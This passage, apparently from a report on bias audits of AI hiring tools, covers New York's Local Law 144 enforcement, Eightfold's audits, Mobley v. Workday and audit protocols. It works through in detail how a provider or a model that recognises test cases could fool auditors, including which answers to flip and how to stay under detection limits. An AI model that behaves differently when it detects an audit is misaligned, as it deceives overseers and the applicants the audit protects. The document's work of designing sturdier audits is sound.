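A company can also show auditors and users different things by mistake. TikTok gives approved researchers data through a special interface. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes an earlier audit which found that the interface returned inaccurate information about videos and left out some that were still public. The faults affected research on the 2024 European Parliament elections, and TikTok appeared to have fixed them in September 2024.

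Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite these discrepancies as evidence that fairwashing is more than a theoretical danger. But the discrepancies don't reveal a motive, and at least some of them have an innocent explanation. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), TikTok acknowledges that its interface doesn't always return live figures, and earlier research found that the figures were often much lower than those on the platform. Views accumulate over time, so an outdated count will usually be too low even if nobody altered it.

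Some omissions are harder to attribute to delay. The same paper found that TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces left out data fields that users' browsers received. These fields seemed to concern the detection of AI-generated content or limits on sharing. A company might leave them out to hide how it moderates content, or because nobody thought researchers needed them. It would help to know whether the errors consistently make the company look better and whether they affect only auditors. TikTok's repair is consistent with an honest mistake, but a company caught cheating would probably do the same.

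An auditor who compares a hiring tool's answers during a test with its answers in public use would face the same problem, because different software versions or random variation can make the two differ even when the company is honest.

### How New York City has enforced its audit law

Local Law 144 is the best place to look for similar conduct in discrimination audits, because it has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023. So far, its record mostly shows how easily an employer can avoid a meaningful audit without deceiving anyone.

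For *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large study of compliance, student investigators checked 391 employers. They found posted audits at only 18 (fewer than 5%) and the required notices to applicants at 13. These figures are now old, and they don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used a covered tool and an outsider can't tell which. *Null Compliance* concluded that such data couldn't show whether the law was reducing discrimination.

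The definition of a covered tool leaves employers much of this discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that recruiters give the score and their own judgement equal weight can argue that no audit is required, even if recruiters nearly always follow the score. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported that some employers claimed to be outside the definition, and that many didn't record applicants' race and sex.

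In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The comparison doesn't cover employers that posted no audit.

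The Department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the Department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence if most complaints don't reach it. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers such audits, the Department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

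The Department's lack of expertise was part of the problem. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that it was not expert in either AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The Department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But Levine may not focus on Local Law 144 soon. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April review of the Department's priorities, covers hotel fees, subscriptions, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies, but doesn't mention the law.

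### A published audit, read closely

Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) presents an audit of software that interviews job candidates and helps assess their answers. The auditor was BABL AI, an independent firm, but Eightfold ran the tests itself in May 2026. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules for such audits let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

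| Comparison | Source of the interviews | Source of the group labels | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1,645 real candidates | Candidates' own statements | 0.990 |
| Age | 2,880 real candidates | Inferred | 0.902 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1,666 interviews with a language model playing candidates | Names generated for each group | 0.963 |
| Sex and race combined | The same number of artificial interviews | Names generated for each group | 0.939 |

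The result for sex is fairly solid, despite excluding 1,235 candidates, or 43%, whose sex was unknown. Based on the age figures, about 69% of these candidates scored at or above the median, compared with 75% of those included. Assuming half of the excluded candidates were women, the ratio would fall to 0.80 only if about 55% of those women and about 84% of the excluded men scored at or above the median. Nothing in the published figures suggests a difference that large.

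The result for race is much weaker evidence. Eightfold didn't have enough real data, so it had a language model play candidates, using 12 personas and names that signalled each group. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups differed by only six interviews out of 238. But the answers came from the language model, not from Black, Asian or White people. The test might catch a system that reacts to names, but not one that reacts to how people from different groups actually talk about their work. The earlier study of 1,396 people's conversations suggested that chatbots can respond to such differences. If the scoring model never sees the candidate's name, the test is even less informative.

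The scoring method also hides differences among the higher-scoring candidates. About 73% of the real candidates scored "at or above" the median. At most half of any group can score strictly above its median, so more than a fifth of the candidates must have been tied at it. The measure therefore mostly separates the lowest-scoring quarter or so from everyone else, which is of little use to an employer who interviews only the top tenth. The city's rule counts only scores *above* the median, and with this many ties, that could give quite different ratios, higher or lower. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the law's metrics, argues more generally that comparing groups at the median can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

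A "pass" for disparate impact means that every ratio in these tests was above 0.80, a threshold the law doesn't require. Customers can change the job descriptions, questions and scoring criteria, so an employer's version may behave differently from the audited one. To its credit, Eightfold is open about much of this, clearly labeling the artificial data and stating that no audit can certify a model as free of bias.

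Eightfold's other audit, reported in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), uses only real records and covers software that matches candidates to jobs. The audit's lowest ratio is 0.88. Eightfold again ran the tests, and the comparison by race leaves out 85.6 million records with no stated race, about 85% of the total. With 15.5 million records left, chance differences are negligible, but the data can't be used to check whether people who state their race get typical scores.

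Neither audit shows any sign of cheating. But neither compares the system's answers in the vendor's tests with answers obtained independently, so both audits would probably look the same if the system had adapted to the tests.

### Is weak enforcement the greater threat?

This record supports the view that adaptive models are a smaller problem than weak enforcement and employer discretion. A model can mislead an auditor only if an audit takes place. Even if the systems behind all 18 audits posted in the 2024 study had cheated, the other 373 employers had posted no result to falsify. An employer with a bad ratio also has safer options than fraud, such as deciding that its tool isn't covered or not acting on the result.

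That view is probably right for New York City today, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore adaptation, because stricter enforcement would change the incentives. Volkswagen needed approval to sell its cars, and Meta faced billions of dollars in costs. Vendors now have much less reason to cheat under Local Law 144, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day and a poor ratio alone doesn't lead to a fine.

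A single misleading audit of a hiring tool is also more serious because many employers can rely on the same vendor's audit. Eightfold's matching software accounts for about 100 million candidate records over two years. Better enforcement would lead more employers to obtain audits but wouldn't correct a misleading one.

### No documented case of a model acting alone

None of the research or reporting discussed so far documents a deployed model that responded differently to a discrimination audit than to real applications without its provider intending it to. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detector, Meta's employees chose the searches, and TikTok's discrepancies were not caused by a model recognising an audit.

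Of these cases, the closest to an AI system modelling its auditors happened in Taiwan. After Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers, Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements more often to people in other countries, apparently as a by-product of how the systems normally distribute advertisements. This shows that an automated system can shift harm away from the place under scrutiny without a plan to do so, but the system was responding to a restriction and didn't have to recognise a test.

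The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because hardly anyone could notice. Finding a case would require comparing a model's audit answers with its decisions about similar real applicants, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to do that. The effect could also be as small as ten changed answers in 400. Volkswagen eventually confessed and Meta left internal documents, but if a model acted alone, there might be no confession or documents.

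Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that such a model is in use and, if it is, a 5% chance that anyone would have discovered and reported it by now. Hearing of no case should lower their estimate only to about 19%. The disguised hiring tests by Vohra and Ravikiran, described earlier, are better evidence against the worry.

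## Audits that hide the test or check it against a second source

Researchers have proposed three ways to audit a provider that may answer dishonestly. The auditor can keep some right answers secret, compare the provider's answers with decisions from another source, or hide which of the provider's answers count. The evidence for all three comes from proofs and from simulations on public datasets, not from audits of real hiring tools.

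### Keeping the right answers secret

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider an auditor who has collected cases with known right answers, such as posts that any sound content filter should let through. The auditor sends the cases to the provider, measures the usual parity gap in the results, and counts the answers that differ from the known ones. A provider that flips answers to close the gap should also give more wrong answers, so the auditor treats too many mismatches as a sign of manipulation.

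The reference answers have to be secret, so a public dataset is a poor reference. A provider that knows the answers, and knows how many mismatches the auditor will accept, can look for a list of answers that passes both checks. Such a list must exist, because otherwise even an honest and fair provider would fail.

Suppose the auditor of the 400-applicant tool has a list of the suitable applicants, and the tool's real decisions match it 80% of the time, which leaves 80 mismatches. The provider has to change ten women's rejections to acceptances. If it knows the list, it can pick ten suitable women whom the tool wrongly rejected. The mismatches fall to 70, so the tool looks fairer and more accurate than it is. If the list is secret and the provider picks ten rejected women at random, about eight changes will create a mismatch and two will remove one, bringing the total to 86.

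An auditor would struggle to notice even that, since an honest tool's count would typically vary by about eight between samples. On an easier task, where honest tools match the list 98% of the time, the same ten changes would raise the count from 8 to about 18, well outside the normal variation.

Experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained models to predict employment from Minnesota census data and to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. They then falsified the models' answers using four standard methods for making models fairer. These methods work equally well for faking fairness, because both tasks require closing the gap between groups with as few changes as possible. The provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, nearly always the model's whole gap.

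They then increased the auditor's secret set from 100 to 5,000 cases and allowed the provider no more errors than the most accurate model they had trained. That limit is strict enough to fail an honest provider with a slightly worse model. Even so, the gap the provider could hide shrank to zero only for smiling, the easiest task. In the other three settings, the provider could still hide some unfairness however many cases the auditor used.

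The same paper proves that secret answers are useless if they select both groups at equal rates. Evening out the provider's answers then never moves them further from the right ones. This is awkward for hiring, because an auditor who believes that men and women in the pool are equally qualified will have just such a list. (The paper's formula for less extreme cases has a sign error. For two audit cases and a list half as far from parity as the error limit allows, it gives a detection probability of 1.16. The corrected figure is about 0.06.)

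Hiring is also more like the hard tasks than like smiling. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that real hiring data has no definitive right answers, and that models may have seen public datasets during training. A model that has memorised the auditor's reference set is in much the same position as a provider that knows the list. The paper instead builds new tasks from live job descriptions, with the right answer fixed in advance. The answers are then new to the model, but it may recognise constructed cases as tests more easily.

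Recognition alone doesn't defeat this design, because the analysis already assumes that the provider recognises every query. But the check can miss a model that becomes both fairer and more accurate when it detects a test, because its answers move closer to the right ones. Realistic cases would make that change in behaviour less likely, but wouldn't make the comparison with the secret answers more sensitive.

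### Comparing the audit with decisions from elsewhere

A known right answer shows what a system should do, which may differ from what it does. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, in the fairwashing paper that supplied the single-source argument, instead compare the provider's audit answers with a second record of its own decisions. Their protocol has six steps:

1. The provider opens a special interface for the auditor.
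2. The auditor submits a set of queries.
3. The provider answers them all with its real system or all with a doctored one.
4. The auditor records the answers.
5. The auditor collects decisions from a source that the provider has not doctored, such as the public website, and counts how often they conflict with the audit answers.
6. The auditor gives two separate verdicts, one on whether the answers are fair and one on whether they are honest.

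Separate verdicts are useful to a regulator, because discriminating and concealing discrimination may call for different legal responses.

If the auditor can match each public decision exactly to an audit query, a single conflict exposes the provider. The match is often imperfect, for example because the public site accepts only a résumé and the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. Some conflicts will then occur even if the provider is honest.

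The simulation used the Adult census data and a model that predicts high incomes. The real model had an impact ratio of 0.24, far below the required 0.80. To pass, the simulated provider had to turn 32% of women's negative results into positive ones. The auditor guessed gender from the last letter of French first names, with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the audit caught the manipulation 70% of the time.

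At that error rate, an honest provider would produce about 7 conflicts in 127 checks, and the auditor would raise the alarm at more than 12. The paper's formula predicts about 43 conflicts for this provider, which would make detection almost certain. But the formula applies the 32% to every answer, while the provider changes only women's negative results. This difference may explain part of the shortfall.

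An appendix compares four ways of falsifying the answers:

| Method | Share of eligible answers changed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flip women's negative results | 32% | 70% |
| Raise women's scores | 54% | 57% |
| Flip the women closest to the cut-off | 30% | 37% |
| Flip women's negative results at random | 36% | 80% |

The methods in the first and last rows have nearly identical definitions, so the gap between 70% and 80% suggests these figures are fairly noisy. The 37% figure is the most worrying, because a provider that can see its own scores would naturally choose the women closest to the cut-off.

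More cross-checks help detect manipulation, but they use up queries the auditor needs to measure fairness. With about 340 cross-checks, the audit caught every manipulation, but its estimate of the impact ratio had a 57% margin of error, too wide to show whether the system was fair.

The hiring tool in the 400-applicant example is harder to catch than the simulated provider because it changes a smaller share of its answers. The 12.6% conflict rate worked out earlier applies only if the auditor checks women whom the tool really rejects. Across all 400 applicants, the ten changed answers are 2.5% of the total and raise the conflict rate only from 5.8% to 8.0%. With 127 random checks, the auditor would catch the tool's provider about 22% of the time, and checking all 400 applicants would raise that only to about half.

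A better plan is to check the 80 women whom the provider reports as selected. All ten false answers are in that group, so checking everyone in it would catch the provider more than 99% of the time. An auditor who submits the same application through both channels would not need to guess anyone's gender. But language models can give different answers to identical requests, so the auditor would have to repeat each application to tell manipulation from random variation.

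As explained earlier, the provider must not supply the expected error rate, because it could misstate it, and such small differences make that deception easier. The hiring tool's provider would only have to persuade the auditor that first names mislead it 8.0% of the time instead of 5.8%. The auditor would then catch the provider no more often than it falsely accuses honest ones, however many checks it runs.

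The weakest assumption is that the provider hasn't manipulated the second source. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their internet addresses and imitate ordinary users so the provider can't identify them on the public site. That might work against a provider that checks where requests come from, but not against a model that recognises artificial applications by their text. Such a model would treat those applications equally well through both channels, so comparing the two would reveal no conflicts.

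An auditor can catch such a model only if the second source consists of decisions about real people, or about applications that the model can't tell from real ones. Realism therefore matters more here than when the auditor relies on secret answers. Real decisions are hard to collect in hiring, where rejected applicants typically get a brief message from the employer and never see the tool's score.

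### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues propose an audit called R²esPIR, in which the provider knows the possible test cases but not which ones the auditor will read. The two sides agree on a large pool of cases. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random sample and calculates the parity gap as usual.

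The auditor retrieves each answer using private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts a list that has a 1 at the position of the wanted answer and 0s everywhere else. The provider, which cannot decrypt the list, multiplies its table of answers by it and sends back a result that only the auditor can read. For a table of 128 kilobytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval takes about a millisecond.

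To catch false answers, the auditor relies on canaries, cases whose true answers it already knows. If the provider changes m of T answers at random, the auditor has k canaries, and each has a probability q of escaping the provider's notice, then the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

1 − (1 − q × m / T)^k

The paper suggests getting the true answers from the provider's public interface or from paid human labellers. The public interface is better because a human label records the correct answer, so an honest mistake by the system would look like a lie. In practice, canaries are therefore a small second source and depend on the same assumption that the source has not been manipulated.

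In the paper's main example, the auditor reads 400 answers from a pool of 2,000. The two groups are the same size, and the provider's gap is 0.01 above the tolerance. The auditor has five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed. In an ordinary audit of 400 cases, the provider needs only two changes, and the canaries catch it 2% of the time.

In the hidden audit, the provider can't be sure which answers the auditor will read, so it has to allow for an unlucky sample. The paper's formula for the number of changes is:

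(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

Here d is the gap in the pool, ε is the tolerance, and δ is the risk of failing that the provider accepts. The smaller group has n members in the sample and N in the pool. A 95% chance of passing requires (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220, changes. The canaries would catch that many changes about 37% of the time.

### Does the provider really need 220 changes?

The theorem shows that 220 changes are enough to pass, but the provider may need fewer. Only ten of them close the gap, and the other 210 or so are a safety margin based on a deliberately cautious estimate of how much the sample could differ from the pool. A refined version in the paper's appendix reduces the total to 198.

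With a realistic tolerance such as 0.10, 220 changes would turn a gap of 0.11 favouring men into a gap of 0.11 favouring women, and the provider would probably fail. The formula makes sense only if the tolerance is at least 0.21.

The table gives approximate figures for the same example with a tolerance of 0.10, using the ordinary sampling error of a random sample instead of the paper's cautious bound. The figures assume that the tool selects about half of the applicants in each group.

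| Changes in the pool of 2,000 | Chance of passing | Chance that a canary exposes a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just over 40% | 0% |
| 10 | About 50% | 2% |
| 80 | About 95% | 15% |

A provider that accepts an even chance of passing therefore needs only ten changes. That is 0.5% of the pool, the same share as two changes in 400, so the chance of detection is also the same. This provider has a good chance of passing even without changes, because its gap exceeds the tolerance by only 0.01, which is small compared with the sampling error.

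The hidden audit still makes cheating riskier. The provider passes the ordinary audit undetected 98% of the time, but its best strategy against the hidden audit succeeds only about 80% of the time. For the screening tool's provider, which has to hide 0.05 instead of 0.01, the chance would fall from about 90% to about 74%. These reductions are useful but much smaller than the jump from 2% to 37% suggests.

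The extra protection comes entirely from the randomness of the sample. If the auditor reads more of the pool, the provider needs a smaller safety margin, and if the auditor reads all of it, the hidden audit becomes an ordinary one. The randomness also hurts honest providers, since a system with a gap just below the tolerance would fail nearly half the time.

Godinot and colleagues also calculated results for seven combinations of dataset and protected trait. In each, the auditor read half of the pool and the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. Hiding the sample roughly doubled the chance of detection. With five canaries, for example, the chance rose from 10.7% to 20.5% for race in the COMPAS criminal records.

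That doubling comes mostly from how the calculation treats the provider. The safety margin was larger than the tolerance in all seven settings, so no number of changes could satisfy the formula. The paper acknowledges this problem for some settings and instead counts the changes needed to eliminate the whole gap. Eliminating the whole gap rather than half of it, in a pool twice the size of the audit set, takes four times as many changes, which is twice the share of answers.

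A provider that wanted only the stated 80% chance of passing could make far fewer changes. For race in COMPAS, if selection rates are near one half, ordinary sampling error implies that about 94 changes would be enough, instead of 156. Detection would then rise from 10.7% to about 13%, instead of to 20.5%.

### Small groups and too few canaries

The results are weakest when one group is small, as in the HateDay posts described earlier. The gap there was also tiny, so the provider had little to hide. Even by the paper's generous count, it needed to change just 26 of 36,450 answers. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection was 2.8%, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary audit.

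The same thing happens in the main example if women make up 10% of the pool. Two changes among the 200 women are then enough to reach the tolerance, and five canaries would expose those changes about 0.4% of the time. Godinot and colleagues recommend pools with many members of each group, and samples that include enough of both. They also suggest asking for the smaller group's answers first, so that the provider must make any later corrections in the larger group, where each change has less effect.

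The number of canaries is a more basic limit. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study an auditor who checks a model owner's claimed statistics by independently testing some of the answers. They prove that the number of checks must grow in proportion to 1/g, where g is the size of the error the auditor wants to catch, so catching an error half as large takes twice as many checks. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false answers in a pool of 2,000, an auditor would need about 520 random canaries, all unnoticed by the provider, which is far more than five.

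Choosing canaries that the provider is likely to alter, as described earlier, partly makes up for this. If all five canaries are women whom the real system rejects, and the provider changes 80 decisions, all for rejected women, the chance of detection is about 43%, compared with about 6% for two such changes in an ordinary audit. A provider that suspects this can instead turn some men's acceptances into rejections, which closes the gap just as well when the groups are the same size.

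Hiding which cases the auditor will read does very little against a model that recognises artificial cases. The provider sends the whole pool through its system, and a model that recognises the pool as a test can treat everyone in it more fairly, so whichever answers the auditor reads will look fair. Godinot and colleagues make the related point that passing may be weak evidence of fairness outside the pool if its cases are unrepresentative.

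Canaries could expose such a model, but only if their true answers come from decisions the model treated as real. An artificial application submitted through the public website might get the same favourable treatment as it would in the audit. A pool of real or convincingly realistic applications would help more than any amount of encryption, though the provider would still know the pool was for an audit.

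### How realistic can the cases be?

Making test cases look real can change the results. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, 2025) rewrote test prompts to resemble ordinary use, and deceptive answers fell by up to 29% in one model. Rewriting a prompt may also change the task, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had been reacting to being tested.

The best evidence that auditors can remove the cues comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply and had a model write a new one. They then used GPT-5.2 to classify whether each conversation came from a test. It labeled 5.12% of the replayed conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each of six groups of conventional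 tests.

The earlier calculation about partial recognition assumes that the screening tool approves every woman whose application it takes for a test. With the rates for conventional tests, the audit could overstate the women's selection rate by about 61 percentage points, but with the rates for replayed conversations, it would understate it by about 0.2 points.

That comparison assumes that hiring data would behave like chat data. Williams and colleagues left out the most relevant traffic by excluding enterprise accounts, requests from other companies' software, and conversations with file attachments, which many people would use to submit a résumé. They measured misbehaviour such as lying about tool use, and didn't compare how the model treated different groups. A model might also tell the two kinds of conversation apart in a subtler way that a direct question doesn't reveal.

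Replaying real cases also gives control back to the provider, which holds the logs. An outside auditor could use public conversations instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates of how often models misbehaved were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The paper acknowledges that developers have better access to representative data than outside auditors, and suggests that better public datasets could narrow the gap.

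For hiring, a public collection would also need to record applicants' groups. *PopResume* (2026) notes that datasets of real résumés usually omit this information for privacy reasons. If an auditor adds names or other signals to indicate an applicant's group, the applications may look artificial again.

Employers, hospitals and civil-society groups could instead each test a system with their own confidential cases and share only the totals. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for this. For each of two groups of people, every participant reports how many it asked about and how many got a positive answer. Adding up these counts gives one parity gap for all the cases combined, without anyone having to reveal a file.

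Some participants may secretly work for the provider. In a simulation with 20 honest participants and a true gap of 0.23, two dishonest ones could invent enough cases to bring the measured gap within the tolerance. The protocol therefore collects the totals in many small rounds and gives less weight to participants whose numbers are inconsistent with their earlier reports. With this protection, moderately and very unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest. Models only slightly over the tolerance were still the hardest to judge, because a small distortion can change the verdict.

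Biswas and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell the participants' queries from ordinary traffic and that dishonest participants don't coordinate. The first assumption is more plausible for an employer testing last month's applicants through its normal account than for a regulator that has announced an audit. It would also hold for a model that looks for artificial text, as long as the participants send real files unaltered.

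## Audits based on real decisions, verified models or a model's internals

Instead of using test cases, an auditor can count the decisions a tool has already made about everyone who applied. There is then no audit set for a provider or model to detect. With more access, an auditor could also demand proof of which model produced each answer, or examine the model's internals for signs that it has detected a test.

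### Counting every real decision

Suppose the tool in the 400-applicant example screens 20,000 people in a year, half of them men and half women. It selects 5,000 men and 3,500 women, so the impact ratio is still 0.70. If the employer still selects 5,000 men, it can reach 0.80 only by selecting 500 more women. If the number of places is fixed at 8,500, 278 women have to replace 278 men. In the black-box audit, ten false answers had the same effect on the ratio without benefiting any real woman.

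The best argument for outcome audits is that when every real decision counts, a provider can improve its ratio only by changing real results, whatever proxy its tool relies on and however misleading its explanations are. A model that treats people fairly only when it suspects an audit would have to treat everyone fairly, because any applicant's result may count.

Large samples also make lucky scores very unlikely. A tool with a true ratio of 0.70 had about a one-in-eight chance of reaching 0.80 on a sample of 200 men and 200 women. With 10,000 of each, the ratio's standard error is about 0.012, so 0.80 is roughly eight standard errors away, and a developer could try thousands of versions without one passing by chance.

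An employer can still falsify or omit records, but real applicants, unlike artificial ones, can contradict the employer. To reach 0.80 by omission, the employer would have to delete 1,250 of the 6,500 rejected women. An auditor who independently found 20 rejected women and looked them up in the records would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If the employer instead relabelled 500 rejected women as selected, asking 20 of the 4,000 women listed as selected whether they really were would expose the change about 93% of the time.

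### How the ratio can improve without helping women

Recruiters may never consider the extra women. Suppose they interview one in five of the people the tool selects, so that 1,000 men and 700 women get interviews. If the employer then advances 500 more women but puts them on a list that no recruiter opens, the screening ratio rises to 0.80 while the interview ratio stays at 0.70. The screening figures would hide the unequal interview results, the reverse of *Connecticut v. Teal*, where a balanced total hid an unequal first stage. An auditor therefore needs figures for both stages.

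An employer could also choose the extra women carelessly. Suppose 80% of the people the tool selects would do the job well, compared with 20% of those it rejects. If the employer picks 500 of the rejected women at random, about 100 of them will do well, and the share of good performers among selected women will fall from 80% to 72.5%. The impact ratio would be the same if the employer had instead searched carefully for 500 women the tool had underrated. A year later, the employer could cite the women's weaker performance as evidence that its old standard was right.

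The ratio also depends on who applies. If a chatbot on the careers page discourages 1,250 women from applying whom the tool would have rejected anyway, the women's selection rate becomes 3,500 out of 8,750, or 40%. The ratio reaches 0.80 although the employer has selected the same people. An auditor can't detect this from the applications alone, and would need to know who visited the page or saw the advertisement.

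Finally, an audit of real decisions finds harm only after it has happened. An employer that counts once a year learns of the disparity after 500 women have missed out. Monthly counts would be much better for an employer this size. In a typical month, with about 833 applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.62 to 0.79, which already excludes 0.80, and about 42 women would have missed out. Monthly checks also make a false alarm more likely, so the auditor should use a stricter test. An employer with 400 applicants a year would need about four years to collect as much data as the larger employer collects in a month. Tests before release therefore remain necessary, even though a system can adapt to them.

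### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over AI hiring tools shows how slowly real outcomes reach a court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer had rejected him. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application.

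Mobley's run of rejections was enough to raise a suspicion, but only a comparison of selection rates between groups could show that age or race had anything to do with it. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which they took from a Workday witness. There were more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance independently, about 1 in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. Real chances vary widely between people and jobs, so such runs must be much more common than that.

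The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The remaining claims are about results, so Mobley doesn't have to prove what Workday intended or how its tools behave in tests.

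In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explained that the central issue was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40, and that common evidence could settle this for everyone, however much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. Mobley needed only plausible allegations at this stage. The EEOC had supported him earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), but federal agencies now give disparate impact low priority, so private lawsuits like this one matter more.

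Most of the rulings in 2026 on which claims could proceed also favoured the applicants:

- In March, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because, as Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains, the complaint didn't allege that the tools could detect that person's cancer or asthma.
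- In June, she allowed an amended disability claim, which alleges that the software infers illness from signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This is close to the proxy in the 400-applicant example. She also let claims under California law proceed for applicants who live elsewhere.
- In the same ruling, she struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report.
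- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually. Each could still rely on group statistics, but few could afford to obtain and analyse them alone.

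Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, on which the court has not ruled. Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says that two companies built the three challenged features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. One of them, Fetch, suggests past applicants to recruiters. Fetch is hard to audit by counting rejections because people it never suggests may not know a job was open.

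Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so they would report rejections whether or not the employer had enabled a feature. A better comparison would check whether older applicants' selection rate fell relative to younger applicants' after employers switched a feature on.

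Vendors and employers can also both escape responsibility, since a vendor can say that employers make the decisions and an employer can blame the software. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that in October 2026 Connecticut stopped accepting the use of such software as a defence to a discrimination claim.

### What data the plaintiffs can obtain

Comparing outcomes by age requires applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the data the plaintiffs have obtained. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes. The plaintiffs therefore appear to have no impact ratio for the age claim more than three years into the case.

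Part of the problem is that the vendor runs the tool but the employers own the records. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday's contracts make each customer the owner of its data, so the court found that Workday didn't control it. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but some of the employers they approached told them to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

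The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay. In July 2025, Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that used its HiredScore features, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025). The lawyers received a customer list that October, but by mid-January 2026 they had sent no subpoenas to those employers. Lin sharply criticised this in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

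Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), an administrator first checks whether each person applied to an employer that used the AI features. The parties then ask the employers what the software recommended, and the plaintiffs have to show that it did not recommend the people in the collective, which an applicant can't tell from a rejection email.

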